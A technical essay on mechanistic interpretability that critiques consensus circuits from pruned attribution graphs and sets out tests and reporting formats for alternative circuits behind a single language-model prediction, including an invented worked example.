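Suppose e1 is the last step to the output, while e3 and e4 each connect a different part of the input to e1. Every view then has a complete pathway, through e3 in views 1 and 2 and through e4 in views 3 and 4. But the consensus circuit is e1 alone, with nothing connecting it to the input. Lowering τ to 0.5 gives a graph with e1, e2, e3 and e4, a combination that no setting produced.

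Thresholds alone can keep e3 and e4 from ever appearing together, even though both edges carry their usual signals throughout. Their separation therefore doesn't show that they belong to rival mechanisms. Suppose e3 is one of ten edges leaving an input node, each with a score of 0.03, so the node's total influence is 0.3. Another input node has only one outgoing edge, e4, with a score of 0.1. Views 1 and 2 keep only the most influential nodes but nearly all the edges between them, so they keep e3 and drop e4 along with its node. Views 3 and 4 keep more nodes but only the stronger edges, so they keep e4 and drop e3.

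### When the consensus is just the strictest view

This pattern cannot occur if the views are nested, meaning that each stricter view is contained in every looser one. Varying only the edge threshold produces nested views. The consensus is then the same as the strictest view, and s(e) only measures how strict the pruning can get before it removes e.

The main example in an earlier version of Parekh's paper uses three settings, and its edge counts are what we would expect if the three views were nested. Together the views contain 25,478 edges, of which 625 are in all three and form the consensus. Leaving out the setting with thresholds of 0.6 for nodes and 0.95 for edges increases the consensus to 6,917 edges, so that setting must be the strictest, although Parekh calls it the loosest. Leaving out either of the other settings doesn't change the consensus.

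If the views are nested, they have 625, 6,917 and 25,478 edges. The overlaps between pairs would then be 625 / 6,917 = 0.09, 625 / 25,478 = 0.025 and 6,917 / 25,478 = 0.27, with an average of 0.13. This range and average match those reported in the paper.

Pruning the graph once, at the strictest setting, would therefore have left essentially the same 625 edges. When views are nested, low overlap means only that they differ in size. Parekh instead takes the low overlap as a sign that the views disagree and that their consensus is informative. The views' nodes overlap more, at 0.34 on average, but that figure also depends on the views' sizes.

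The core also depends on which settings the analyst includes. Another set of three settings, the strictest of which was 0.65 for nodes and 0.94 for edges, gave a core of 887 edges. The 25-view experiment, which combined five node thresholds with five edge thresholds, gave a core of 180 edges. At least 445 of the original 625 core edges were therefore no longer in the core, although neither the model nor the attribution graph had changed. Adding a setting can never enlarge the core, so "kept in every view" means little unless the analyst also gives the settings.

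### How well the core explains the prediction

The newest version of Parekh's paper reports that the consensus circuit is 28 times smaller than the union of all the views and retains 86% of the complete graph's influence. The advantage holds for 94% of prompts on Gemma and 95% on Llama. This version also adds 50 reasoning tasks in arithmetic, common sense and science. In the earlier version, which used Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the consensus circuit was about 40 times smaller than the union and retained 78% of the influence in the main example and 83% on average over 20 prompts. Some consensus circuits were about twice as large as others, with 625 edges for "The capital of France is" and 1,288 for "The largest planet in the solar system is".

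Choosing edges by consensus worked somewhat better than ranking them by influence. In the main example, the core retained 78%, while the 625 edges with the highest individual influence retained 73%. This is probably because pruning removes unimportant nodes first, so the surviving edges are more likely to connect into pathways. The strictest view alone would have the same advantage.

Parekh also tested the core by activation patching, on 20 prompts. The test divided the residual stream into slots, one for each combination of layer and token position. It set randomly chosen slots to zero, restored the clean signals in the slots that the consensus circuit uses, and measured how far the logit of the correct token recovered. For comparison, Parekh restored a random set of slots and a matched set. A second version used signals from another prompt instead of zeros, and an ablation test measured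 how far the logit fell when the chosen slots were removed.

| Average change in the correct token's logit | Consensus slots | Random slots | Matched slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery after zeroing | 19.4 | 6.8 | 1.6 |
| Recovery after swapping between prompts | 7.3 | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| Drop after ablation | 22.2 | 20.1 | 16.1 |

After zeroing, the consensus slots recovered more than the random ones on 18 of the 20 prompts and more than the matched ones on 17. The consensus slots' average recovery was close to the ceiling of 22.2. This is good evidence that the consensus circuit passes through parts of the network that matter.

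The other two tests are less convincing. After swapping, the consensus slots did better than the random ones on only 12 prompts and better than the matched ones on 13, which could easily happen by chance. Ablating random slots did almost as much damage as ablating the consensus slots. The swapping result deserves at least as much weight as the larger result from zero ablation, given the doubts about that method.

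None of these tests isolates the consensus edges, because a slot contains the whole residual-stream vector at one layer and position, including signals that belong to contingent edges or to no edge in any view. If a consensus edge and a contingent edge start from the same slot, restoring the slot restores both.

The newest version also claims to prove that circuits become less faithful as they retain less influence, and it uses retained influence to flag low-confidence outputs for human review. The reported precision is 78% and recall is 90%. This is a practical use for attribution graphs, but a prediction's confidence is weak evidence of how many mechanisms produced it.

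### How 78% and 45% fit together

In the main example, the core retains 78% of the influence, and Parekh reports that contingent edges carry 45%. These figures add up to 123%, so they cannot be shares of one total.

The 45% comes from a different calculation, which adds up the influence of each group's individual edges and divides by the total for all edges found in at least one view. By this measure, the core has 47.2% and the contingent edges have 45.2%. Most of the edges, about 18,600, account for the remaining 7.6% and are in neither tier, although the paper also reports no noise edges.

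Long pathways can look more important when one adds up edges than when one measures what reaches the output. Suppose a direct edge carries 78 units of influence to the output and a chain of three edges carries the other 22. The chain accounts for 22% of what reaches the output. Adding up edges counts its 22 units three times, which gives it 66 units out of 144, or 46%.

The importance of contingent edges is better judged by how much influence they add to the core. The tier has 6,214 edges, but 2,497 of them are in only one of the three views and would not count as contingent under a rule that requires at least half. The edges in exactly two views do qualify, and adding all 6,292 of them to the core raises the influence retained from 0.78 to 0.88. In the experiment with 25 views, adding the edges in at least half of the views but not all of them raised it from 0.72 to 0.82. Contingent edges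 therefore add about ten percentage points in both cases, which is worth reporting but much less than "45% of the influence" suggests.

### Reading contingent edges as alternative pathways

Parekh interprets the most influential contingent edges as alternative routes to the prediction. The main support is that the weaker of two real pathways could easily be contingent. If one pathway carries 60% of the influence and another carries 25%, strict pruning may keep only the first, while looser pruning may keep both. A case study in the paper shows such a pair, with one short path in every view and another in only some. *The Parliament in the Model* likewise suggests that edges with low inclusion frequencies may mark where the model uses redundant pathways.

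Edges that are kept under only some pruning settings are a reasonable place to look for a second pathway. But the pruned views all come from one graph with one set of weights, so they are not independent observations of the model. When an edge appears in one view and not in another, only the threshold has changed.

An edge's inclusion frequency largely reflects its strength. In the main example, the core and contingent tiers have similar total influence, but the contingent tier has about ten times as many edges, so an average core edge has about ten times the influence of an average contingent one. A weaker edge may belong to a second pathway or be a minor part of the first. Ameisen and colleagues often find several features with similar roles in one graph and group them into "supernodes" to make the mechanism clear. If five features all represent Texas, strict pruning might keep only the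 strongest two. The edges from the other three would then be contingent, although they belong to the same step from Dallas to Austin.

The tiers can also miss alternative mechanisms. If two pathways are equally strong, both may survive every setting, which makes all their edges core. For example, the size and last-digit pathways for 36 + 59 could both be core even though they are separate mechanisms. A silent backup, by contrast, is likely to be missing from both tiers.

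Some mechanisms are missing even from the unpruned graph. Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they show what information an attention head moved but not why the head attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Their graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option, but doesn't show how the model worked out that 1945 was correct. If the model had two ways of directing its attention to that option, no pruning thresholds would reveal them.

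An edge can have high influence without supporting the answer. A path might survive pruning because it suppresses "Austin" or promotes "Dallas". Such a path would be part of the computation, but it would not be an alternative route to "Austin".

Parekh's experiments don't settle the matter. In one test, Parekh deleted single edges from the attribution graph and recalculated the total influence. The correlation between an edge's inclusion frequency and the resulting drop in influence was only 0.29, though the average drop was about 18 times larger for edges in all three views than for edges in two. Some relation was to be expected, because pruning keeps edges that have influence in the graph. The test used only the graph, so it could not show what the edges do in the original model. The patching experiments used the original model, but they tested the slots on the consensus circuit and did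 not test contingent pathways separately.

In an analysis closer to a search for an alternative, Parekh removed the core from the graph, recalculated influence on what was left, and selected the edges that carried most of it. This took 35,725 edges, 57 times as many as the core, and together with the core they retained 96% of the influence. Much of the remaining influence is therefore spread thinly, and these totals give no evidence of a compact second circuit, though a small alternative pathway could still exist among those edges. This analysis could not reveal a backup, because deleting edges from the graph does not change any feature's activity.

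### What would make a contingent edge part of an alternative mechanism

The edge must first belong to a complete pathway from input to output, and all of that pathway's edges should appear together in at least one view. High inclusion frequencies are not enough, as e3 and e4 show. If the pathway differs from a core pathway only in which features fill the same role, it is better to group those features and treat the two pathways as one.

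The pathway then needs to have an effect in the original model. Graph influence is a fair guide to where to look for such effects. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of ablating the first on the second. But when they perturbed the substitute model and the original in the same way, the results were similar one layer later and diverged increasingly over further layers. A test of a pathway, especially a long one, should therefore do more than confirm single edges. It should change a feature near the start and check that the later features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

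A test of the contingent pathway has to target features that are not on the core pathway. The circuit-tracer software from Hanna and colleagues lets users change the value of a feature at a specific layer and position, which affects everything that takes that feature as input. If the core and contingent pathways share the feature, users can't tell which pathway caused the result.

Finally, the contingent pathway should have a distinct effect when the core pathway is removed. Suppose the logit margin is 4.0 in the normal run, 3.8 without the contingent pathway, 1.0 without the core pathway and −1.0 without either. The contingent pathway then adds 0.2 to the margin when the core pathway is present and 2.0 when it is absent, which is enough to keep the answer correct. This would be good evidence that the contingent pathway is an alternative route that acts mostly as a backup.

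If the margin without either pathway were 0.8 instead, the contingent pathway would contribute only 0.2 in both situations, a small addition to the total. The model would still give the right answer without either pathway, so something else must be sufficient. The contingent edges could have the same inclusion frequencies in both cases.

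## How to report alternative circuits

Tests of a contingent pathway may show that it is a minor branch, a backup or a second mechanism, or they may be inconclusive. A good report states which of these results the tests gave and claims no more than they support.

### Four claims of rising strength

| Claim | Minimum test | Wording that fits the test |
|---|---|---|
| The edge is sensitive to settings | Change one setting, keep everything else fixed and repeat the search | "This edge survives 13 of 25 pruning settings" |
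| The subgraph is also sufficient | Run only its edges in the original network, and compare it with random subgraphs of the same size | "With all other signals from prompt X, this subgraph has a margin of 1.9, against 3.0 for the full model" |
| The pathway is also active in the unablated prediction | Remove it from the intact network while holding its rivals at their normal signals | "Removing this pathway lowered the margin by 1.4" |
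| It is a different mechanism | Find a prompt on which the two suspected rules disagree, and remove each pathway in turn | "One pathway depends on the city and the other on the name" |

An edge can look stable or unstable for reasons unrelated to the setting under test. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of simple logical proofs. They compared circuits from an ordinary model with circuits from a version in which 75% of the weights are zero. They listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in each circuit, and the lists overlapped by 0.666 on average. But many heads were tied, and the program broke ties in numerical order, which tended to put the same heads in both lists. With random tie-breaking, the overlap fell to 0.028.

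A setting may have a real effect on which circuit is found but little effect on what that circuit does. When Bayat Makou and colleagues moved to the next higher or lower pruning threshold, their circuits grew or shrank by a factor of two to three, but transfer efficiency changed by at most 5.5 percentage points.

A claim of sufficiency can be a false positive if the replacement signals supply part of the answer, or if the test also removes components that push towards another answer. The claim should therefore always name the replacement. A pathway that is sufficient in isolation may not have been active in the normal run, so the low-overlap pair that Chen and colleagues found for the "Mary" task supports only a claim of sufficiency.

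As in the toy example, researchers should freeze the rivals so that they can't compensate when the pathway is removed. If the margin then falls, the pathway was contributing. If it doesn't, researchers should also read the pathway's signal directly, in case it feeds a saturated component. To show that the pathway's normal signals were enough for the answer, they need to freeze the pathway and remove the rivals. The model should still give the answer after this, but not when the pathway is removed too. A pathway that is one term in a sum can be active without being sufficient, and the report should then describe it as a contribution.

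Two circuits are most often mistaken for different mechanisms because they share few edges, but a one-sided ablation can cause the same mistake. Sheng and Fu removed the components that were in the circuits for proofs combining several rules but not in the circuits for single rules. In the sparse model, accuracy on the combined proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single rules stayed at 99.5% or higher. These components clearly matter for combining rules, but the single-rule proofs may just be harder to disrupt. Ruling that out requires a matching ablation that harms the single-rule proofs and spares the combined ones.

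### Formal tests for a circuit

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns the comparison with random circuits into a statistical test. The test uses 100 random circuits, each built by adding random paths from input to output until it reaches a chosen size. The null hypothesis is that the candidate circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90% of the time. It is rejected at the 5% level if the candidate is more faithful than at least 96 of the 100 random circuits. A similar test for partial necessity checks whether removing the candidate does more damage than removing a random circuit.

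Three stricter tests compare the candidate with an ideal circuit:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each outscore the other on about half of the prompts.
- Independence: with the circuit removed, the score of the remaining network should be statistically independent of the full model's score.
- Minimality: removing any edge should change the circuit's score more than removing an edge from a useless path would. Shi and colleagues get their useless paths by adding random ones to the circuit.

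A circuit passes these three tests when the data fail to reject the ideal, so passing is easier with a small dataset. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference. The equivalence test also ignores the size of the differences between the circuit's scores and the model's. A circuit that scores 0.001 below the model on every prompt fails, while one that scores 3 points above the model on half of the prompts and 3 points below it on the rest passes.

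Two circuits in networks compiled from known programs passed all three tests. Researchers had found four other circuits in trained transformers. Of these, the circuit for continuing repeated patterns passed independence and minimality, the one for completing Python comments passed only minimality, and the ones for the "Mary" task and the year task passed none. Those last two are far from arbitrary, though, because both were more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model. About 20% of the edges in the "Mary" circuit and 50% of those in the year circuit could be removed without much loss of faithfulness.

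None of these tests is a search for rival circuits, but independence can reveal that one exists. If a network has two parallel pathways and the candidate circuit contains only one, the rest of the network can still do the task, and its score will probably rise and fall with the full model's. Minimality, by contrast, counts against a circuit that includes both a main pathway and its backup. The test removes one edge at a time, so every edge of the backup looks unnecessary. Such a circuit will probably fail, so the report should use joint ablations to justify the extra edges.

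In the removal tests for the "Mary" and year tasks, replacing only the circuit's signals with signals from a corrupted prompt surprisingly did more harm than replacing every signal in the model. This may be because removing only the circuit leaves in place components that push towards the wrong answer. The pattern disappeared with zero ablation, and Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

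### What the report should contain

Sheng and Fu end with a list of what every circuit study should state, and Méloux and colleagues make similar recommendations about stability. Adapted to alternative circuits for one prediction, a report needs:

- **Prompt:** the exact text, the model version, the answer and the rival answer. For a task, the dataset as well.
- **Graph:** what the nodes and edges are, and whether queries and keys count separately. For an attribution graph, also the substitute model and the share of influence that runs through error nodes.
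- **Ablation:** the replacement signals, the prompts they came from, and whether the test kept single edges or whole components.
- **Metric:** the logit margin or whatever else the study measured.
- **Search:** the method, every threshold tried, the rule for breaking ties, the number of runs and what varied between them.
- **Overlap:** the overlap between runs, next to the overlap of random selections of the same size.
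- **Margins:** each alternative alone, each with its rival removed, and the network with both removed.
- **Open questions:** what the tests left undecided.

The random comparison matters because overlap can be high by chance. When Sheng and Fu repeated a search on the same model, the results overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80, but random selections of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77 in the sparse model. Treating queries and keys as one node or two made little difference, changing the share of nodes in a circuit by at most 0.024 at their main threshold.

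Méloux and colleagues also want studies to report how much a circuit's error varies when the search runs on resampled data, which overlap alone does not measure. They say a study must disclose if a mechanism appears only under particular settings. They also recommend varying the strength of the intervention.

A single prompt provides no dataset to resample, so the researcher can instead vary the replacement signals by taking them from many prompts.

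### A specimen report

The following prediction and all its numbers are invented.

**Prediction.** The model continues "Mozart was born in Salzburg, so his native language was" with "German". The metric is the logit of "German" minus the logit of "Italian".

The attribution graph contains two candidate pathways of four edges each. P runs from "Salzburg" through features for Austria and German-speaking countries. Q runs from "Mozart" through features for the composer and for German-speaking people. They share only the last edge, which links a "German"-promoting feature to the output, so their edge overlap is 1/7, or 0.14. P remains in the graph at all 25 pruning settings, and Q remains at 13.

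**Tests.** All interventions were on the original model and used replacement signals from 20 sentences about other people. "Removed" means replacing the pathway's own features and leaving the shared last step free to respond. A second prompt replaces "Mozart" with "Verdi", so the city and the name suggest different languages. The table gives average margins, and each margin had the same sign in all 20 runs. Wherever the margin is positive, "German" is also the model's most likely next word.

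| Intervention | Mozart, Salzburg | Verdi, Salzburg |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| P removed | 0.7 | −2.1 |
| P removed, Q frozen at its normal signals | 0.6 | −2.2 |
| Q removed, P frozen at its normal signals | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| P and Q removed | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Only P and the last step run | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Only Q and the last step run | 0.9 | −1.7 |

Q is sensitive to the pruning settings. Each pathway's normal signals are enough to produce "German" when the pathway runs alone with these replacement signals. Both pathways were active in the original prediction, where removing P lowered the margin by 2.4 and removing Q lowered it by 1.4. On the Verdi prompt, P still favours German, but Q favours Italian. The model therefore has two ways of predicting the language, one based on the city (P) and one on the name (Q), which share their last step.

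Three questions remain undecided. Error nodes carry 15% of the graph's influence, so there may be a third pathway. The graph does not show why the attention heads attend to the city and the name. The two rules gave different answers only on the Verdi sentence, so the finding may not extend to other people and cities.

Suppose the Mozart margin with P removed and Q frozen were −0.5 instead of 0.6. Then Q's normal signals would not have been enough to produce the answer. The margin of 0.7 in the row above would mean that Q changed its signals after P was removed and that this change restored the answer. A researcher could still report that Q contributed to the prediction and can take over from P, but not that either pathway was already enough. Q's inclusion frequency and its score when running alone would be the same in both cases.

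### Five ways to present the same searches

Suppose ten searches each stopped at the first sufficient circuit, and six returned P while four returned Q. P and Q share their last edge, L. With neither pathway running, the isolated network has a margin of −0.4. These ten results look very different in the five reporting forms.

| Form | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Consensus circuit: edges in every search | L, with nothing connecting it to the input |
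| Majority vote: edges in more than half of the searches | P and L |
| Core plus alternatives | L as core and P as contingent, with Q counted as noise |
| Set of distinct circuits | P with L, and Q with L |
| Range of importance for each edge | L: 1.3 to 2.3; the rest of P: 0 to 2.3; the rest of Q: 0 to 1.3 |

Consensus and majority vote work well when there is one mechanism and the search is noisy. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend keeping the edges found in most runs as a practical way to identify stable structure. A consensus can differ from every individual result. When Parekh used nine pruning settings that were not nested, the consensus matched one of the nine results on only 8 of 50 prompts. Both methods also assume that every search targets the same mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) makes the same objection to averaging scores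 over a dataset, which treats every example as an instance of one computation and can return only one circuit.

Parekh's tiers also depend on frequency, so reporting a core plus alternatives does not solve the problem. In the example, this format keeps the pathway that the search happened to find more often and rejects the other.

Reporting a set of distinct circuits keeps both pathways connected and visible, but the number of circuits depends on how long the researcher searches. Méloux and colleagues suggest describing a probability distribution over circuits instead, with circuits from resampled data as a first approximation. Reports should present the resulting frequencies as properties of the search, because even if P appears in 60% of searches, the model may use both pathways every time.

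The best way to report alternative circuits for a single prediction is to name each candidate pathway and include a table of margins, like the one in the specimen, to show how the pathways combine. A consensus circuit is a useful addition if it is labelled as the part the candidates share.

### Ranges over equally good models

Reporting a range of importance comes from statistics, where many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the film in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, made it into a method. They start with a reference model and define the Rashomon set as every model in a chosen class whose expected error is at most ε higher:

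R(ε) = {f : error(f) ≤ error(reference) + ε}

A model's reliance on a variable is its error when that variable is scrambled, divided by its normal error. A reliance of 1 means the model doesn't use the variable, and 2 means that scrambling it doubles the error. The method reports the lowest and highest reliance among all the good models in the class. Suppose two models predict illness equally well, one from weight and the other from waist size. Reliance on weight might then range from 1 to 2, which would mean that weight is useful but replaceable. If the lowest value were 1.5, every good model in the class would rely on weight.

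Fisher and colleagues applied this to COMPAS, a commercial system that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. They could not inspect the system, so they studied a broad class of models that predicted its scores. They concluded that race, sex and their proxies were probably not the dominant factors.

For circuits, the set would contain every circuit C in one network that reaches a chosen faithfulness, and the importance of an edge e would be

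F(C) − F(C without e)

with its lowest and highest values over the set. A lowest value well above zero would mean that every good circuit depends on the edge. A range from zero to a high value would mean that the edge matters in some circuits and that others do without it.

The idea only partly carries over to circuits. Fisher and colleagues can bound the range over a whole class of simple models, such as linear ones, but they describe the calculation for neural networks as an open problem. A circuit search finds only some of the good circuits, so the true range may be wider than the reported one. For example, an edge that seems necessary after ten searches may prove replaceable after an eleventh.

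A Rashomon set contains separate models, any of which an analyst might have chosen, whereas two circuits in one network exist together and may both contribute to the same answer. The range for an edge of P shows that some sufficient circuits don't include that edge, but an ablation in the intact network is still needed to determine whether P was active when the model answered "German".

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) also concludes from the Rashomon effect that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the set of equally good models. Another training run could produce a model that performs as well but works differently inside. This is a strong reason not to generalise from one trained model to another, but not an objection to explaining a prediction that a particular model has already made.

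### Practical objections

**Searching for alternative circuits can take too much compute.** Bayat Makou and colleagues needed about 736 GPU-hours to extract 75 circuits, or about ten GPU-hours each, which limited how many samples and thresholds they could try. Faster search methods are not always a good substitute. At the same circuit size, the faster EAP-IG recovered only 2–15% of the accuracy of their larger models, while ACDC recovered 79–99%.

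Most of this compute goes into searching for candidates, and testing a few known ones on one prompt takes much less. The specimen has six interventions, two prompts and 20 replacements, which makes 240 runs of the model. Trying more pruning settings takes almost no extra time, and Parekh's whole procedure added 0.19 seconds to graph computation. But the number of joint ablations grows quickly, from 4 combinations for two pathways to 32 for five. Researchers with limited compute should test the two or three strongest candidates together before searching for more, and state which combinations they left out.

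A reader who only wants the result needs one sentence, such as "The model chose 'German' through two pathways, one from the city and one from the name, and either was enough." The table of margins supports that sentence, and the settings can go in an appendix or a data file. Omitting the settings saves little space and makes it impossible to tell whether another study has contradicted the result or used a different test.

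A consensus circuit can leave out a rare but important pathway. This is a serious problem for any reporting format that selects edges by frequency, including the certified circuits of Anani and colleagues, which abstain on components without a stable vote. Selecting alternatives by their effect solves this. A pathway belongs in the report if removing it together with its alternative changes the answer, even if only one search found it. When the report covers a whole task, it should also give the share of prompts that depend on each pathway.

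**Any faithful circuit will do if it predicts interventions.** Chen and colleagues come close to this view when they call each circuit one valid realisation among many. The view has some merit. If two descriptions predict the same result for every intervention of interest, choosing between them is a matter of convenience, and the simpler one is better.

But predicting interventions is a much harder test than reproducing the answer. In the specimen, a report that contained only P would explain why the model output "German", and running P alone would confirm it. A reader of that report would also expect removing P to eliminate the answer, but the margin stays at 0.7. The reader would expect a confident "German" for Verdi too, where the model's output is nearly tied. A circuit must include Q to predict both results correctly. Anyone who accepts the objection therefore still has to look for alternatives,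 because an unreported pathway is one of the main reasons a faithful circuit fails to predict an intervention.
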